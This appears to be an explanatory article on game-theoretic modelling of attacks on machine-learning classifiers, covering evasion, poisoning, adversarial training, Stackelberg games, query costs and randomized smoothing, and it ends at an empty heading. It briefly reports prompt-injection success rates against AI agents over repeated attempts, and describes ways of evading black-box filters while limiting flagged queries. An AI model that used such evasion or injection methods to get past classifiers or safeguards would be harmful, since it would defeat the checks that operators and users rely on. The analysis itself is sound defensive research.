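# Modelling attacks on machine-learning classifiers as repeated games: Poisson signalling games and multi-agent reinforcement learning

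## Attacks on classifiers and the game theory needed to model them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A learned classifier gets its sorting rule from labelled examples instead of from a programmer. Spam filters, malware detectors and fraud checks work this way, and some people profit when an input is misclassified. Adversarial machine learning studies attacks that exploit this and the defences against them. Part of the field uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide, to model the contest between a classifier's operator and its attacker. Some of these games have two moves and can be solved by hand. Others run for so many rounds that researchers use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which simulated attackers and defenders learn by trial and error against each other.

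A website might use a filter to screen submissions from the public before publishing them. The filter turns each submission into a list of features (the words in it, its links, the age of the sender's account) and computes a score for how likely it is to be malicious. It blocks submissions that score above a threshold and publishes the rest. The filter can mistakenly block an honest sender or let a fraud through, and the operator will rarely consider both errors equally bad. Once a month, the operator retrains the filter on the submissions received, using labels from moderators and from users' complaints. Senders learn only whether their submission appeared.

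### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

The usual vocabulary for attacks on such a filter comes from a taxonomy kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The newest edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), by Hamin and four co-authors, came out on 9 November as a draft for comment. It sorts attacks by learning method, by stage of the system's life, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST's release notice (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks against agentic systems, which are AI systems that act with some autonomy. The March 2025 edition has full definitions for simpler, purely predictive systems such as a filter.

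NIST (2025) first divides the attacks by when they happen. In evasion, the attacker changes an input so that a classifier already in use mislabels it. On the website, someone rewords a fraudulent submission until its score drops below the threshold, without changing the filter itself. Data poisoning happens during training. The attacker inserts or alters training data so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. On the website, the attacker sends submissions so that they will be included in next month's training set.

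A poisoning attacker may want to make the filter unreliable for everybody, get a few particular submissions misjudged, or plant a backdoor, a pattern that makes the filter err whenever it appears later. A backdoor requires influence over both the training data and later inputs, which any regular sender to the website has. Control over labels is a separate capability. If moderators label everything, the attacker is limited to what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, where the attacker supplies the examples and somebody else labels them. If user complaints also affect the labels, the attacker can influence them by filing complaints.

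The two attacks can also occur together. A fraud that the classifier misses is a successful evasion, and if no moderator catches it, it enters the training set labelled as an honest submission.

NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and any defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send queries and see the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the features but not the parameters. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but analysts study them because a defence that withstands the best-informed attacker should withstand the others.

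The website's attackers face the harder kind of black-box problem, because they see only the filter's decision and not a score. This gives the filter limited protection. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can also train a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and use that attack on the real target. Lowd and Meek found the same weakness in early work on spam filters. *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (Dasgupta and Collins, 2019) reports that their attacker, who could only query the filter, needed a few thousand queries to find disguises within 17% of the minimum possible cost.

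Some attackers test their methods where the defender can't see them. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the auditing office of the US Congress, describes a case from June 2026 in which attackers used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and refine ways to evade them. Such tests leave no trace in the operator's logs, so a model in which the defender observes every probe would be wrong for them.

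### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The best-known defence against evasion is adversarial training: the operator generates attacks on the classifier while training it, and trains on the attacked inputs with their correct labels. The usual formula is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a submission and $y$ is its true label, honest or malicious. Labelled submissions come from the distribution $D$. The filter is $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the set of numbers that training adjusts. The loss $L$ is large when the filter's output is far from the true label. The attacker changes the submission by $\delta$, chosen from the set $\Delta$ of allowed changes. For images, $\delta$ is a small amount added to each pixel; for text, $x+\delta$ means the submission after the change. The inner max is the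 attack, which finds the allowed change that gives the largest loss for a given filter. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages this loss over all submissions. The outer min is the training, which looks for the filter with the smallest average loss under attack.

One-shot robustness is the matching measurement. The tester fixes $\theta$, lets the attacker make the worst allowed change to each input in a single round, and counts how often the filter still gets the label right.

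NIST counts adversarial training among the three classes of defence that have held up, but notes that it requires heavy computation and usually lowers accuracy on unattacked inputs. For a modeller, the formula's assumptions are more interesting. It lets the attacker make any change inside $\Delta$ without penalty and no change outside it, whereas a real fraudster loses a little with each edit and stops when the text no longer sells anything. Choosing $\Delta$ is hard in security work anyway, because a disguised program still has to run, and methods from image research often produce changes that no real attacker could make. The plain version also attacks honest submissions, though their senders have no wish to look malicious. It keeps $D$ fixed, which excludes poisoning.

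### Players, payoffs and equilibria

The min-max formula is already a small game. Building a richer one requires a few standard terms, which *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025) sets out for security problems.

A player is anyone who acts with an aim and whose choices affect the outcome. On the website, the players are the operator and the attacker; honest senders who never adapt can be treated as part of the data. A strategy is a player's full rule for choosing actions, such as "block everything that scores above 0.8". A payoff is a number for how much a player likes an outcome.

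*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) assigns payoffs to a spammer and a spam filter. The spammer gains 20 for each spam message that gets through and, in the simplest version, loses 1 for each word added as disguise, so adding more than 20 words would lose more than it gains. The filter gains 1 for each correct decision and loses 1 for each spam message it lets through. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate message, depending on the experiment.

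A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. The min-max formula describes a zero-sum game because the attacker maximises the same loss that the operator minimises. The game is not zero-sum under the payoffs used by Dalvi and colleagues, because when the filter blocks a legitimate message, the operator may lose 1,000 while the spammer gains nothing.

Suppose that the website's operator can run only one extra check per submission, on either its links or its text, and that the attacker can hide a fraud in either part. An undetected fraud earns the attacker 3 if it is in the links and 1 if it is in the text, and the check catches any fraud in the part it covers. The operator loses what the attacker earns, so each cell of the payoff table needs only one number.

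| Attacker's earnings | Operator checks links | Operator checks text |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud in the links | 0 | 3 |
| Fraud in the text | 1 | 0 |

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. If the operator always checks links, the attacker's best response is to use the text. The operator then does better to check the text, the attacker moves back to the links, and the cycle repeats. A mixed strategy, which picks actions at random with fixed probabilities, ends this cycle. If the operator checks links three times in four, a fraud in the links earns 3 × 1/4 = 3/4 on average and a fraud in the text earns 1 × 3/4 = 3/4, so the attacker gains nothing by favouring either. If the attacker uses the links one time in four, the operator loses 3/4 on average whichever check it runs. The attacker uses the more lucrative hiding place less often because the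 operator checks it more often.

That pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium: no player gains by changing alone. In Zhu's notation, with $v_i$ for player $i$'s expected payoff, $\sigma_i^*$ for that player's equilibrium strategy and $\sigma_{-i}^*$ for everyone else's,

$$v_i(\sigma_i^*,\sigma_{-i}^*)\;\ge\; v_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i}^*)\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } \sigma_i'.$$

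In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds knowing the commitment. This often fits a filter better, since the operator deploys it and attackers then study it. In the example, an operator who commits to checking links every time loses 1 per submission. One who commits to the three-in-four mixture loses 3/4, even if the attacker knows the probabilities, provided the attacker cannot predict the individual draw. The Stackelberg and Nash results agree here because the game is zero-sum. With payoffs like those of the spam filter they can differ, so the modeller has to decide which game the operator is playing.

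Finding an equilibrium is easy in a table with four cells, but it is impractical for a realistic classifier without further structure. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 different submissions and therefore $2^{1024}$ different filters, a number with more than 300 digits. Dalvi and colleagues state that an equilibrium always exists in the special case where each change either lowers the attacker's payoff by one unit or is impossible, but computing it still requires the exact probability of every possible input. They left open whether an equilibrium always exists in the general case.

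### Three meanings of "dynamic"

The word "dynamic" is ambiguous in this literature. It can mean that the players move one after another, that they play the same game many times, or that their moves change the situation they face next.

In a signalling game, a sender with a hidden type, honest or malicious, sends a message, and a receiver acts on it. Game theorists commonly class it as a dynamic game because the receiver moves second, while Zhu presents it as one-shot. Both descriptions are correct, because the moves are ordered but the game ends after the second one. A website that handles ten thousand submissions a month plays ten thousand separate signalling games, and nothing carries over between them unless the modeller adds a rule for it.

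In the main model of Dalvi and colleagues, the players also move in order. The filter starts as naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up the evidence from each word as if words occurred independently. The spammer, who knows this filter completely, finds the smallest change that gets each message past it. For each message received, the operator then works out which spam messages would have ended up looking like it, and corrects the probability of spam accordingly. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message, the original filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after the spammer added words. The corrected filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages. This recovery depends on the operator moving last, since the spammer adapted only to the old filter. The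 result therefore doesn't show how well a Stackelberg defence would work, because there the attacker responds to the filter actually in service.

In a repeated game, players play the same game round after round and remember earlier rounds. The actions and payoffs stay the same, but strategies can depend on the history, as when an operator tightens the threshold for a month after each wave of fraud. Dalvi and colleagues also tried a version in which the spammer and the filter took turns adapting. When the spammer could only add words, play never settled, and the filter's average payoff swung between two values. Adding words typical of legitimate mail disguised spam in one round, but the filter then learned to associate those words with spam. The spammer stopped using them, and once they no longer appeared in spam, the filter treated them as signs of legitimate mail again. This is the same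 cycle as in the links-and-text table, but across a whole vocabulary. Each side responded only to the other's latest move, without planning ahead or mixing its strategies, so the cycle is weak evidence about how players who plan further ahead would fare.

In a Markov game, the players' actions change a shared state, which affects what they can do next and the payoffs they can receive. If $s_k$ is the state at step $k$ and $a_k$ is the players' joint action, the model must specify the probability of each next state, $P(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k)$. Each player tries to maximize the sum of its payoffs over all steps, usually with later steps discounted. Researchers commonly use Markov games to train simulated attackers and defenders.

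With monthly retraining, the website is a repeated game if the operator can undo the effects of past submissions, and a Markov game if those effects persist. An operator who keeps a clean archive and can rebuild any filter from it without a payoff penalty faces the same game every month, and past submissions matter only because the players remember them. If poisoned examples stay in the training set and limit which filters the operator can train, the training set is a state of the game. The attacker can then send harmless-looking material for months to change that state and benefit later, which a repeated game with unchanging payoffs cannot represent.

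### From the 2004 model to later ones

Dalvi and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic treatment of a classifier whose opponent adapts to it, and much of the later work starts from their set-up. Their paper computes one reply by each side and does not claim that these are Nash strategies, although Dasgupta and Collins describe them that way in their survey. Several later papers used zero-sum games, which can often be solved quickly as linear programs. Globerson and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier against an attacker who deletes the most useful features, and it made fewer errors than a standard method on handwritten digits and spam. Li and Vorobeychik had the defender choose at random among several classifiers, which is a mixed strategy. Brückner and colleagues objected that zero-sum models are too pessimistic, because a spammer's gain need not equal the filter's loss, and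 used games with separate payoffs for the two sides. Such games require general methods for finding Nash equilibria or, where the learner commits first, Stackelberg models, which solve one optimisation problem inside another. In most of the models Dasgupta and Collins cover, the learner moves first, and in some it is also uncertain which type of attacker it faces. Gallego Alcalá (2021) raises a more basic objection in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*. Most game-theoretic work on classifiers requires common knowledge, so that each side knows the other's payoffs and knows that the other knows its own, but opponents in security have every reason to hide this information. Dalvi and colleagues had made a similar assumption and conceded that it would seldom hold, though they thought each side could usually make a rough guess. Gallego Alcalá's alternative,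 adversarial risk analysis, models the problem from the defender's side only and assigns probabilities to what the attacker wants and knows.

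## Deciding whether a dynamic model is worth building

Unlike a one-shot robustness score, a game-theoretic model needs figures for what the attacker wants, knows and spends. An operator should therefore have a reason to build one, and the best reason is that relying on the score would lead to a wrong decision.

### What a one-shot score leaves out

Suppose the website's operator disguises a set of known frauds, runs each past the filter once, and finds that the filter still catches 90%. This figure is useful for comparing two versions of the filter against the same disguises, and for exposing a defence that doesn't work at all. How much more it shows depends on how thoroughly the tester searched for better disguises. If the tester had found the worst allowed change to every fraud, an attacker could not do better by learning from repeated attempts. But searching every possible change is usually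 infeasible, so testers run particular attacks and count the frauds that get through. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that such a test shows only that a specific attack failed.

Real attackers continue after a failure. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed attack templates with attacks that adapt to the defence. It studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. On one small language model, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the best adaptive attack. On a second model, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) attributes gaps of this kind to attackers learning about a fixed defence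 with every round, while the defence retains nothing from the attacks it has blocked or let through.

The number of attempts matters too. Extrapolating from a single attempt is risky, so a modeller who wants the success rate after many attempts has to measure it. VentureBeat reported figures from the safety documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February 2026. Against an agent operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. If attempts had been independent, an attacker with a 17.8% chance each time would almost certainly have succeeded within 30. So the attempts were not independent, perhaps because some tasks are much harder to attack than others.

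A score measured with the filter fixed also leaves out the cost of each attempt, whether anyone would attack at that cost, and how quickly each side updates. Any of these can change which filter the operator should choose.

### Two filters and a persistent attacker

The numbers in this example are invented. Filter A blocks 90% of first tries and filter B blocks 80%, so A looks better in a one-shot comparison. But the attacker learns from each refusal by A, and the chance of success rises from 10% on the first try to 70% on the fifth. The attacker learns nothing useful from B's refusals, so every try against B has a 20% chance of success. The attacker can make up to five tries and stops after a success. The attacker gains 1 from a success and loses 0.25 on each try.

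| Try | Chance against A | A beaten by this try | Value of going on against A | Chance against B | B beaten by this try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.0% | 0.15 | 20% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 32.5% | 0.34 | 20% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 40% | 59.5% | 0.45 | 20% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 55% | 81.8% | 0.50 | 20% | 59.0% |
| 5 | 70% | 94.5% | 0.45 | 20% | 67.2% |

A blocks all five tries with probability 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.45 × 0.3, or about 5.5%, while B does so with probability 0.8⁵, or about 32.8%. B is the better filter unless the attacker gives up after one or two tries.

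To find out whether the attacker would start at all, work backwards from the last decision, a method known as backward induction. If $p_k$ is the chance of success on try $k$ and $c$ is the cost of a try, the value of still having try $k$ available is

$$V_k=\max\{0,\;p_k-c+(1-p_k)\,V_{k+1}\},\qquad V_6=0.$$

The zero is the attacker's payoff from walking away. Against A, the fifth try is worth 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45. The fourth is worth 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30 plus a 45% chance of needing the fifth, for a total of about 0.50. Repeating the calculation back to the first try gives the whole attack a value of about 0.15. The first try alone loses 0.15 on average, but the attacker makes it to reach the later ones. Against B, each try has an expected payoff of 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05 and the odds never improve, so a rational attacker leaves B alone, even though B has the lower score.

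This conclusion holds only if a try costs between 0.20 and about 0.30, where B deters the attacker and A does not. Below that range both filters are worth attacking, and above it neither is. The operator could also make A a deterrent without changing the classifier, by cutting the attacker off after three refusals. Attacking A would then lose about 0.05 on average. The cut-off fails, however, if attackers can return under a new name at little cost and use what they learned from the refusals.

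Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* that a stricter filter can reveal more to an attacker. A restrictive filter accepts only a narrow range of inputs, which makes it harder to evade at first, but an attacker who finds that range gets a close picture of legitimate inputs. The attacks that follow then resemble legitimate traffic, and the operator struggles to detect them or retrain against them. A simpler filter that uses fewer features is easier to evade but reveals less about the legitimate data. Sethi and colleagues therefore want designers to consider the time needed to detect an attack and recover from it, as well as the effort needed to evade the filter.

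B's constant 20% also requires that the five tries be five different disguises or that the filter decide partly at random, because resubmission can't beat a filter that always gives the same answer to the same submission. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies the random case. If a randomised classifier labels an input correctly with probability $p$, it does so $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$, so an attacker who keeps repeating the same input eventually wins. This limits the advantage of mixed strategies. An operator who checks links three times in four lets a fraud in the links through one time in four, so an attacker who loses nothing by resubmitting it needs four submissions on average. Random checks work much better when the attacker loses something with each refused attempt.

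### What a refusal costs

Researchers usually measure the cost of a black-box attack by counting all its queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong count for a security filter, because a refused query can lead to throttling or a ban while an accepted one costs next to nothing. They propose

$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

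where $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ the number that the filter refuses, $c_0$ the small cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the extra cost of a refusal. In the established attacks they examined, the filter refused half or more of the queries.

Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned some of these attacks to cause fewer refusals, and tried one on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were refused, while the redesigned one needed 311, of which 79 were refused. They estimate that under rules like Meta's, which restrict an account after seven violations, the original attack would use up about 25 accounts and the redesigned one about 12. The original attack is therefore better by total queries but worse by accounts used, a reversal like the one for the two filters.

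Two later papers qualify this. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) notes that stealthy attacks can make millions of accepted queries for every hundred refused ones, and at that volume the accepted queries become expensive too. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred refusals are enough to alert a defender. A realistic model of the website would therefore set a price for each kind of query and include some chance that the operator notices the campaign and ends it.

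### A game in which the attacker can stay away

In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) model a game in which both sides face costs and the attacker may do nothing. In the version they analyse fully, the defender chooses between an ordinary classifier and a hardened one, which is more accurate on attacked inputs and less accurate on all others. The attacker controls at most a share $r_{\max}$ of the inputs and chooses whether to attack them. The two sides choose simultaneously, and either may randomise.

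A successful attack earns the attacker $R_+$, a failed one costs $R_-$, and generating either costs $O$. Attacking pays when the success rate exceeds

$$\mu=\frac{O+R_-}{R_++R_-}.$$

With the numbers from the two-filter example ($O$ = 0.25, $R_+$ = 1, $R_-$ = 0), $\mu$ is 0.25. First attempts succeed 10% of the time against A and 20% against B, both below $\mu$, so this rule predicts that nobody attacks either filter. It misses the profitable campaign against A because it treats every attack as a single event. Adding costs improves a one-shot game but doesn't capture learning.

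For the defender, Samsinger and colleagues average the accuracy on ordinary and attacked inputs, weighted by how common each is. Let $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ be the accuracy that hardening loses on ordinary inputs and $\Delta_{\text{rob}}$ the accuracy it gains on attacked ones. If the two classifiers cost the same to run, the defender should keep the ordinary one whenever

$$r_{\max}\le\frac{\Delta_{\text{acc}}}{\Delta_{\text{acc}}+\Delta_{\text{rob}}}.$$

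Samsinger and colleagues applied this to published results for image classifiers. In one well-known case, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 95.2% to 87.3%, and it was worthwhile only if more than about 17% of inputs were attacks. In a second set of results, the threshold was about 10%. They think the real share will often be much lower, perhaps 1%. A robustness score can't show whether hardening is worthwhile, because it measures accuracy when every input is an attack.

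The rule assumes that a missed attack is as harmful as any other error. If it is $k$ times as harmful, the threshold becomes $\Delta_{\text{acc}}/(\Delta_{\text{acc}}+k\Delta_{\text{rob}})$. In a hypothetical case where hardening loses 5 points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains 45 on attacked ones, the threshold is 10% when $k$ is 1, about 1% when $k$ is 10, and over 50% when $k$ is one tenth. The choice of payoffs can therefore matter more than the rest of the model.

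Samsinger and colleagues expect $\mu$ to be close to zero in practice, because attacks take little computation and failed ones usually go unpunished. Attackers would then never choose to stay away. They would always attack as much as they can, and the defender would need only an estimate of $r_{\max}$. That seems right for attackers who rehearse offline, like those in the GAO case, but wrong for those on a platform that bans accounts. Samsinger and colleagues also doubt that mixed equilibria matter much here, since a small change by one side makes the other abandon its mixed strategy.

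Where costs do matter, they affect the kind of attack as well as the number. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Defense Game for NextG Signal Classification* (2022) applies a similar game to classifiers of radio signals. As attacks become more expensive, the equilibrium probability of attack falls, and so does the level of defence worth using. *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues, 2024) extends the earlier game to any number of actions and to attackers with full, partial or little knowledge of the system. Its inputs are 300 measured combinations of accuracy, robustness and computing cost. Some low-cost attacks that researchers had dismissed as irrelevant turned out to be worth using, so testing only the strongest attack would not show which attacks to expect.

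### Update speed decides who leads

Most Stackelberg models of filtering make the operator the leader. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) does too, and assumes that an attacker with several equally good replies picks the one that hurts the operator most.

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, showed that which side leads depends on how often each side updates. The faster player has time to settle on a best response between the slower player's moves, so the slower player should choose with that response in mind, which makes it the leader. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers adapt to it and the operator leads. If the operator retrains every couple of hours and the spammers rewrite their messages once a week, the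 spammers lead. They gain nothing by beating the current filter, so they should write their messages with the retrained filter in mind.

The operator can do better by following than by leading. In one example from Zrnic and colleagues, a linear regression, senders want a high predicted score and can shift their features by a distance of up to $B$. When the operator leads, senders shift as far as they can. When the senders lead, they never shift by more than 1, because they anticipate that the operator will give less weight to inflated features. With $B$ = 2 and a true weight vector of length 1, the operator's loss beyond unavoidable noise is 0.40 when it leads and 0.25 when it follows. The senders' average gain in score is 0.40 when the operator leads and 0.50 when they lead, so both sides prefer the senders to lead. For $B$ ≤ 1, the order makes no difference. Zrnic and colleagues also proved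 that neither side does worse with the senders leading in logistic regression, a simple classifier closer to a spam filter.

These results require a large gap in speed, players who learn well over time, and an operator who can tell how fast the others adapt. In the examples, manipulation never corrupts the labels, which is a serious restriction for the website. If it retrained every day instead of every month, moderators would have less time to check labels, and more labels would be wrong. Leaders can also exploit a fast follower. Zrnic and colleagues cite drivers on a ride-hailing platform who logged off together so that the pricing algorithm would raise fares, and then came back. Still, the operator does have to choose a retraining interval, and testing with a fixed filter doesn't help with that choice.

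### The case for a worst-case guarantee

The opposing view is that this modelling rests on guesses. Nobody outside the attacker's organisation knows how much the attacker values a success or how quickly it learns. In the two-filter example, B stops deterring the attacker if the cost of a try falls from 0.25 to 0.15, and an operator could easily misjudge the cost by that much. An attacker can also behave irrationally, share results with others or buy a better tool. Proving that no allowed change works requires none of this knowledge.

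Randomized smoothing is one way to obtain such a proof. The classifier makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, labels them all and returns the most common label. A small change to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the votes stay the same. Cohen and colleagues calculated exactly how large a shift the vote can withstand. With two classes, noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and a probability of at least $p_A$ > 1/2 that a noisy copy gets the winning label, no change smaller than

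$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and the size of a change is its Euclidean length. For $\sigma$ = 0.5 and $p_A$ = 0.9, $R$ is about 0.64. The proof considers the least favourable classifier that could have produced those votes and shows that even there the majority holds.

The theorem assumes nothing about the attacker, or about the classifier inside the procedure. Within the radius, an attack fails even if the attacker has seen every parameter or learned from a thousand refusals. The cost of attempts and the order of moves don't matter. This is a much stronger result than B's 80%, which falls to 32.8% over five tries. Cohen and colleagues present such guarantees as a way out of a cat-and-mouse game in which stronger attacks had broken many defences that had looked good in tests. For an operator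 who faces unknown opponents and can't tolerate a single failure, this argument seems decisive to me wherever the guarantee covers the changes attackers can make.

Certification covers only some inputs, and fewer as the permitted change grows. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correctly classified under any change of length up to 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. A change of length 1.0 can alter one pixel across its full range or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255. Protection also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, from 67% for the classifier chosen for the smallest length to 44% for the one chosen for the largest. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites several results according to which the largest change that can be certified shrinks towards zero as inputs gain dimensions. Cohen and colleagues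 had answered a similar concern by arguing that larger images tolerate more noise before their content disappears.

The deployed system also only estimates the vote from a sample of noisy copies. Lucas and colleagues tested this defence on small images. When the classifier drew fresh noise for every query, repeated attempts lowered its accuracy below that of a version with fixed noise, even with the 100 copies that the original work used. The guarantee applies to the exact vote, so an operator has to make sure that resampling doesn't give persistent attackers extra chances.

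For the website, the distance limit is the main problem, because a fraudster can rewrite a whole submission, and the rewrites that would still deceive a reader don't all lie within a short distance in feature space. A certificate for a trained filter also doesn't cover poisoning of its next training set. Where a partial guarantee exists, though, the modeller should include it in the game by setting the chance of success for certified inputs to zero on every try. The model is then needed only for the other inputs.

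### A short test for choosing

Raff, Benaroch and Farris suggest in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that other design choices may avert the risk without the expense and lost accuracy of a robust model. It makes sense to look for such choices first. If a real risk remains, the answers to four questions should usually determine which approach to take.

1. Can the operator state a limit that attackers cannot exceed, and certify the classifier up to it with acceptable accuracy? If so, use the worst-case guarantee.
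2. Do attackers get feedback from the live system and further chances to use it? If they don't, run the strongest available one-shot tests and weight the results by the expected share of attacks.
3. Can the operator measure, at least roughly, how success changes over repeated tries, what a refusal costs and how fast each side updates? Without such data a dynamic model mostly returns its own assumptions.
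4. Does the best decision change when those figures vary over their plausible range? If the same filter wins throughout, the simpler score is enough.

The website has no credible limit on rewriting, and its senders see every refusal. Its operator can count the refusals per account, look up what new accounts sell for, and choose when to retrain. A dynamic model is worth trying here, provided its recommendation satisfies the fourth question.

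## Specifying players, information and payoffs

To turn the website's contest into a game, the modeller chooses the players, decides what each one sees and in what order they move, and assigns a payoff to every outcome. Two models of the same filter can lead to opposite defences because they differ in one of these choices, so anyone judging a model should check these choices before looking at its solution.

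### Players

So far the players have been the website's operator and the attacker, and honest senders have been part of the data. This works as long as honest senders write the same way whatever the filter does. If they learn which phrases get a submission blocked and avoid those phrases, a model that holds their behaviour fixed will overestimate false alarms.

Some attackers don't adapt, such as those who run an old script and never update it. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) points out that a model can cover these attackers without making them players. The modeller counts their submissions as background traffic and adjusts the payoff for blocking that kind of submission.

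Attackers with different aims are harder to model. One may want money from each fraud, while another wants to discredit the site. Modellers usually represent them as a single attacker with a hidden type, which works if the attackers don't affect each other. If one attacker's poisoned submissions change the filter that another faces, the two attackers need to be separate players.

### What each side sees and who moves first

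*Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Ríos Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) matches three levels of attacker knowledge to three types of game. A white-box attack is a Stackelberg game, because the defender moves first and the attacker sees the choice. A black-box attack resembles a simultaneous-move game, because the attacker chooses without knowing the defence. In a gray-box attack, the defender moves first but keeps some information private, so game theorists solve it as a signalling game.

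Although the website's attackers can only query the filter, the gray-box template fits best, because the operator moves first and keeps the scores and the threshold private. If the model runs over many rounds, though, the threshold should become less secret, since attackers learn something about it from every decision. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes this uncertainty about a hidden but fixed filter, which a sender can resolve by watching its decisions, from uncertainty about a filter drawn at random each time, where the sender can learn at most the odds.

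A model that assumes a defender's hidden feature stays hidden will overstate the feature's value. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) modelled a network whose defender at first watches only how often each user contacts one valuable server, then adds a second feature, the proportion of a user's connections that fail. The defender's payoff rose while the attacker was unaware of the new feature and fell once the attacker found out. After both sides knew about the feature and had adjusted, the defender was still better off than with one feature but had lost most of the benefit.

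The side that updates more slowly usually moves first, as Zrnic and colleagues showed. How much this order matters depends on the payoffs.

### A payoff table for the filter

Suppose an attacker can send 10 submissions for every 90 honest ones. The attacker can make all 10 bold frauds, make all 10 disguised frauds, or send nothing. Bold frauds earn more than disguised ones but are easier to spot. The operator chooses between a strict and a lenient filter. A blocked fraud costs the attacker €3, the price of a new account. All the figures are invented.

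| Submission | If published (operator, attacker) | If blocked (operator, attacker) | Strict filter blocks | Lenient filter blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0, 0 | −4, 0 | 5% | 1% |
| Bold fraud | −10, +10 | 0, −3 | 90% | 60% |
| Disguised fraud | −4, +4 | 0, −3 | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying these out gives each side's total for every pair of choices. Under the strict filter, for example, false alarms cost the operator 90 × 5% × €4 = €18. Five of the ten disguised frauds get through, which costs it another €20. The attacker earns that €20 but loses five accounts, worth €15 in total.

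| Operator's payoff, attacker's payoff | Bold frauds | Disguised frauds | No frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | −28, −17 | −38, +5 | −18, 0 |
| Lenient filter | −43.6, +22 | −35.6, +26 | −3.6, 0 |

Disguised frauds are the attacker's best choice against either filter. Given that, the operator should use the lenient one and lose €35.60.

The website's payoffs aren't zero-sum, because a false alarm costs the operator €4 and earns the attacker nothing, and a blocked fraud costs the attacker €3 and earns the operator nothing. A zero-sum model would have been easier to solve. The defender would also have received the same payoff in every equilibrium, and the defender's equilibrium strategy would have guaranteed at least that payoff whatever the attacker did.

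The false alarms cause no problem, because a player's best response depends only on the parts of the payoff that the player's own choice can change, and the attacker has no influence over how many honest submissions the filter blocks. The modeller can therefore credit the attacker with €4 for each false alarm without changing the attacker's choices. The same adjustment doesn't work for the lost accounts, because they depend on what both sides do. Crediting the operator with €3 for each blocked fraud would give it a reason to catch frauds beyond the harm they do, and it might choose a stricter filter than it should.

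With such payoffs, the order of moves can change the result. Suppose a new account costs €5. If both sides choose at the same time, disguised frauds still earn the attacker more than bold ones, and the operator does better with the lenient filter whether the attacker sends disguised frauds or none. The operator therefore chooses the lenient filter, the attacker sends disguised frauds, and the operator again loses €35.60. If the operator can visibly commit to the strict filter first, the attacker would lose money on every kind of fraud and so sends none. The operator then loses only the €18 from false alarms.

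### Three models with separate payoffs

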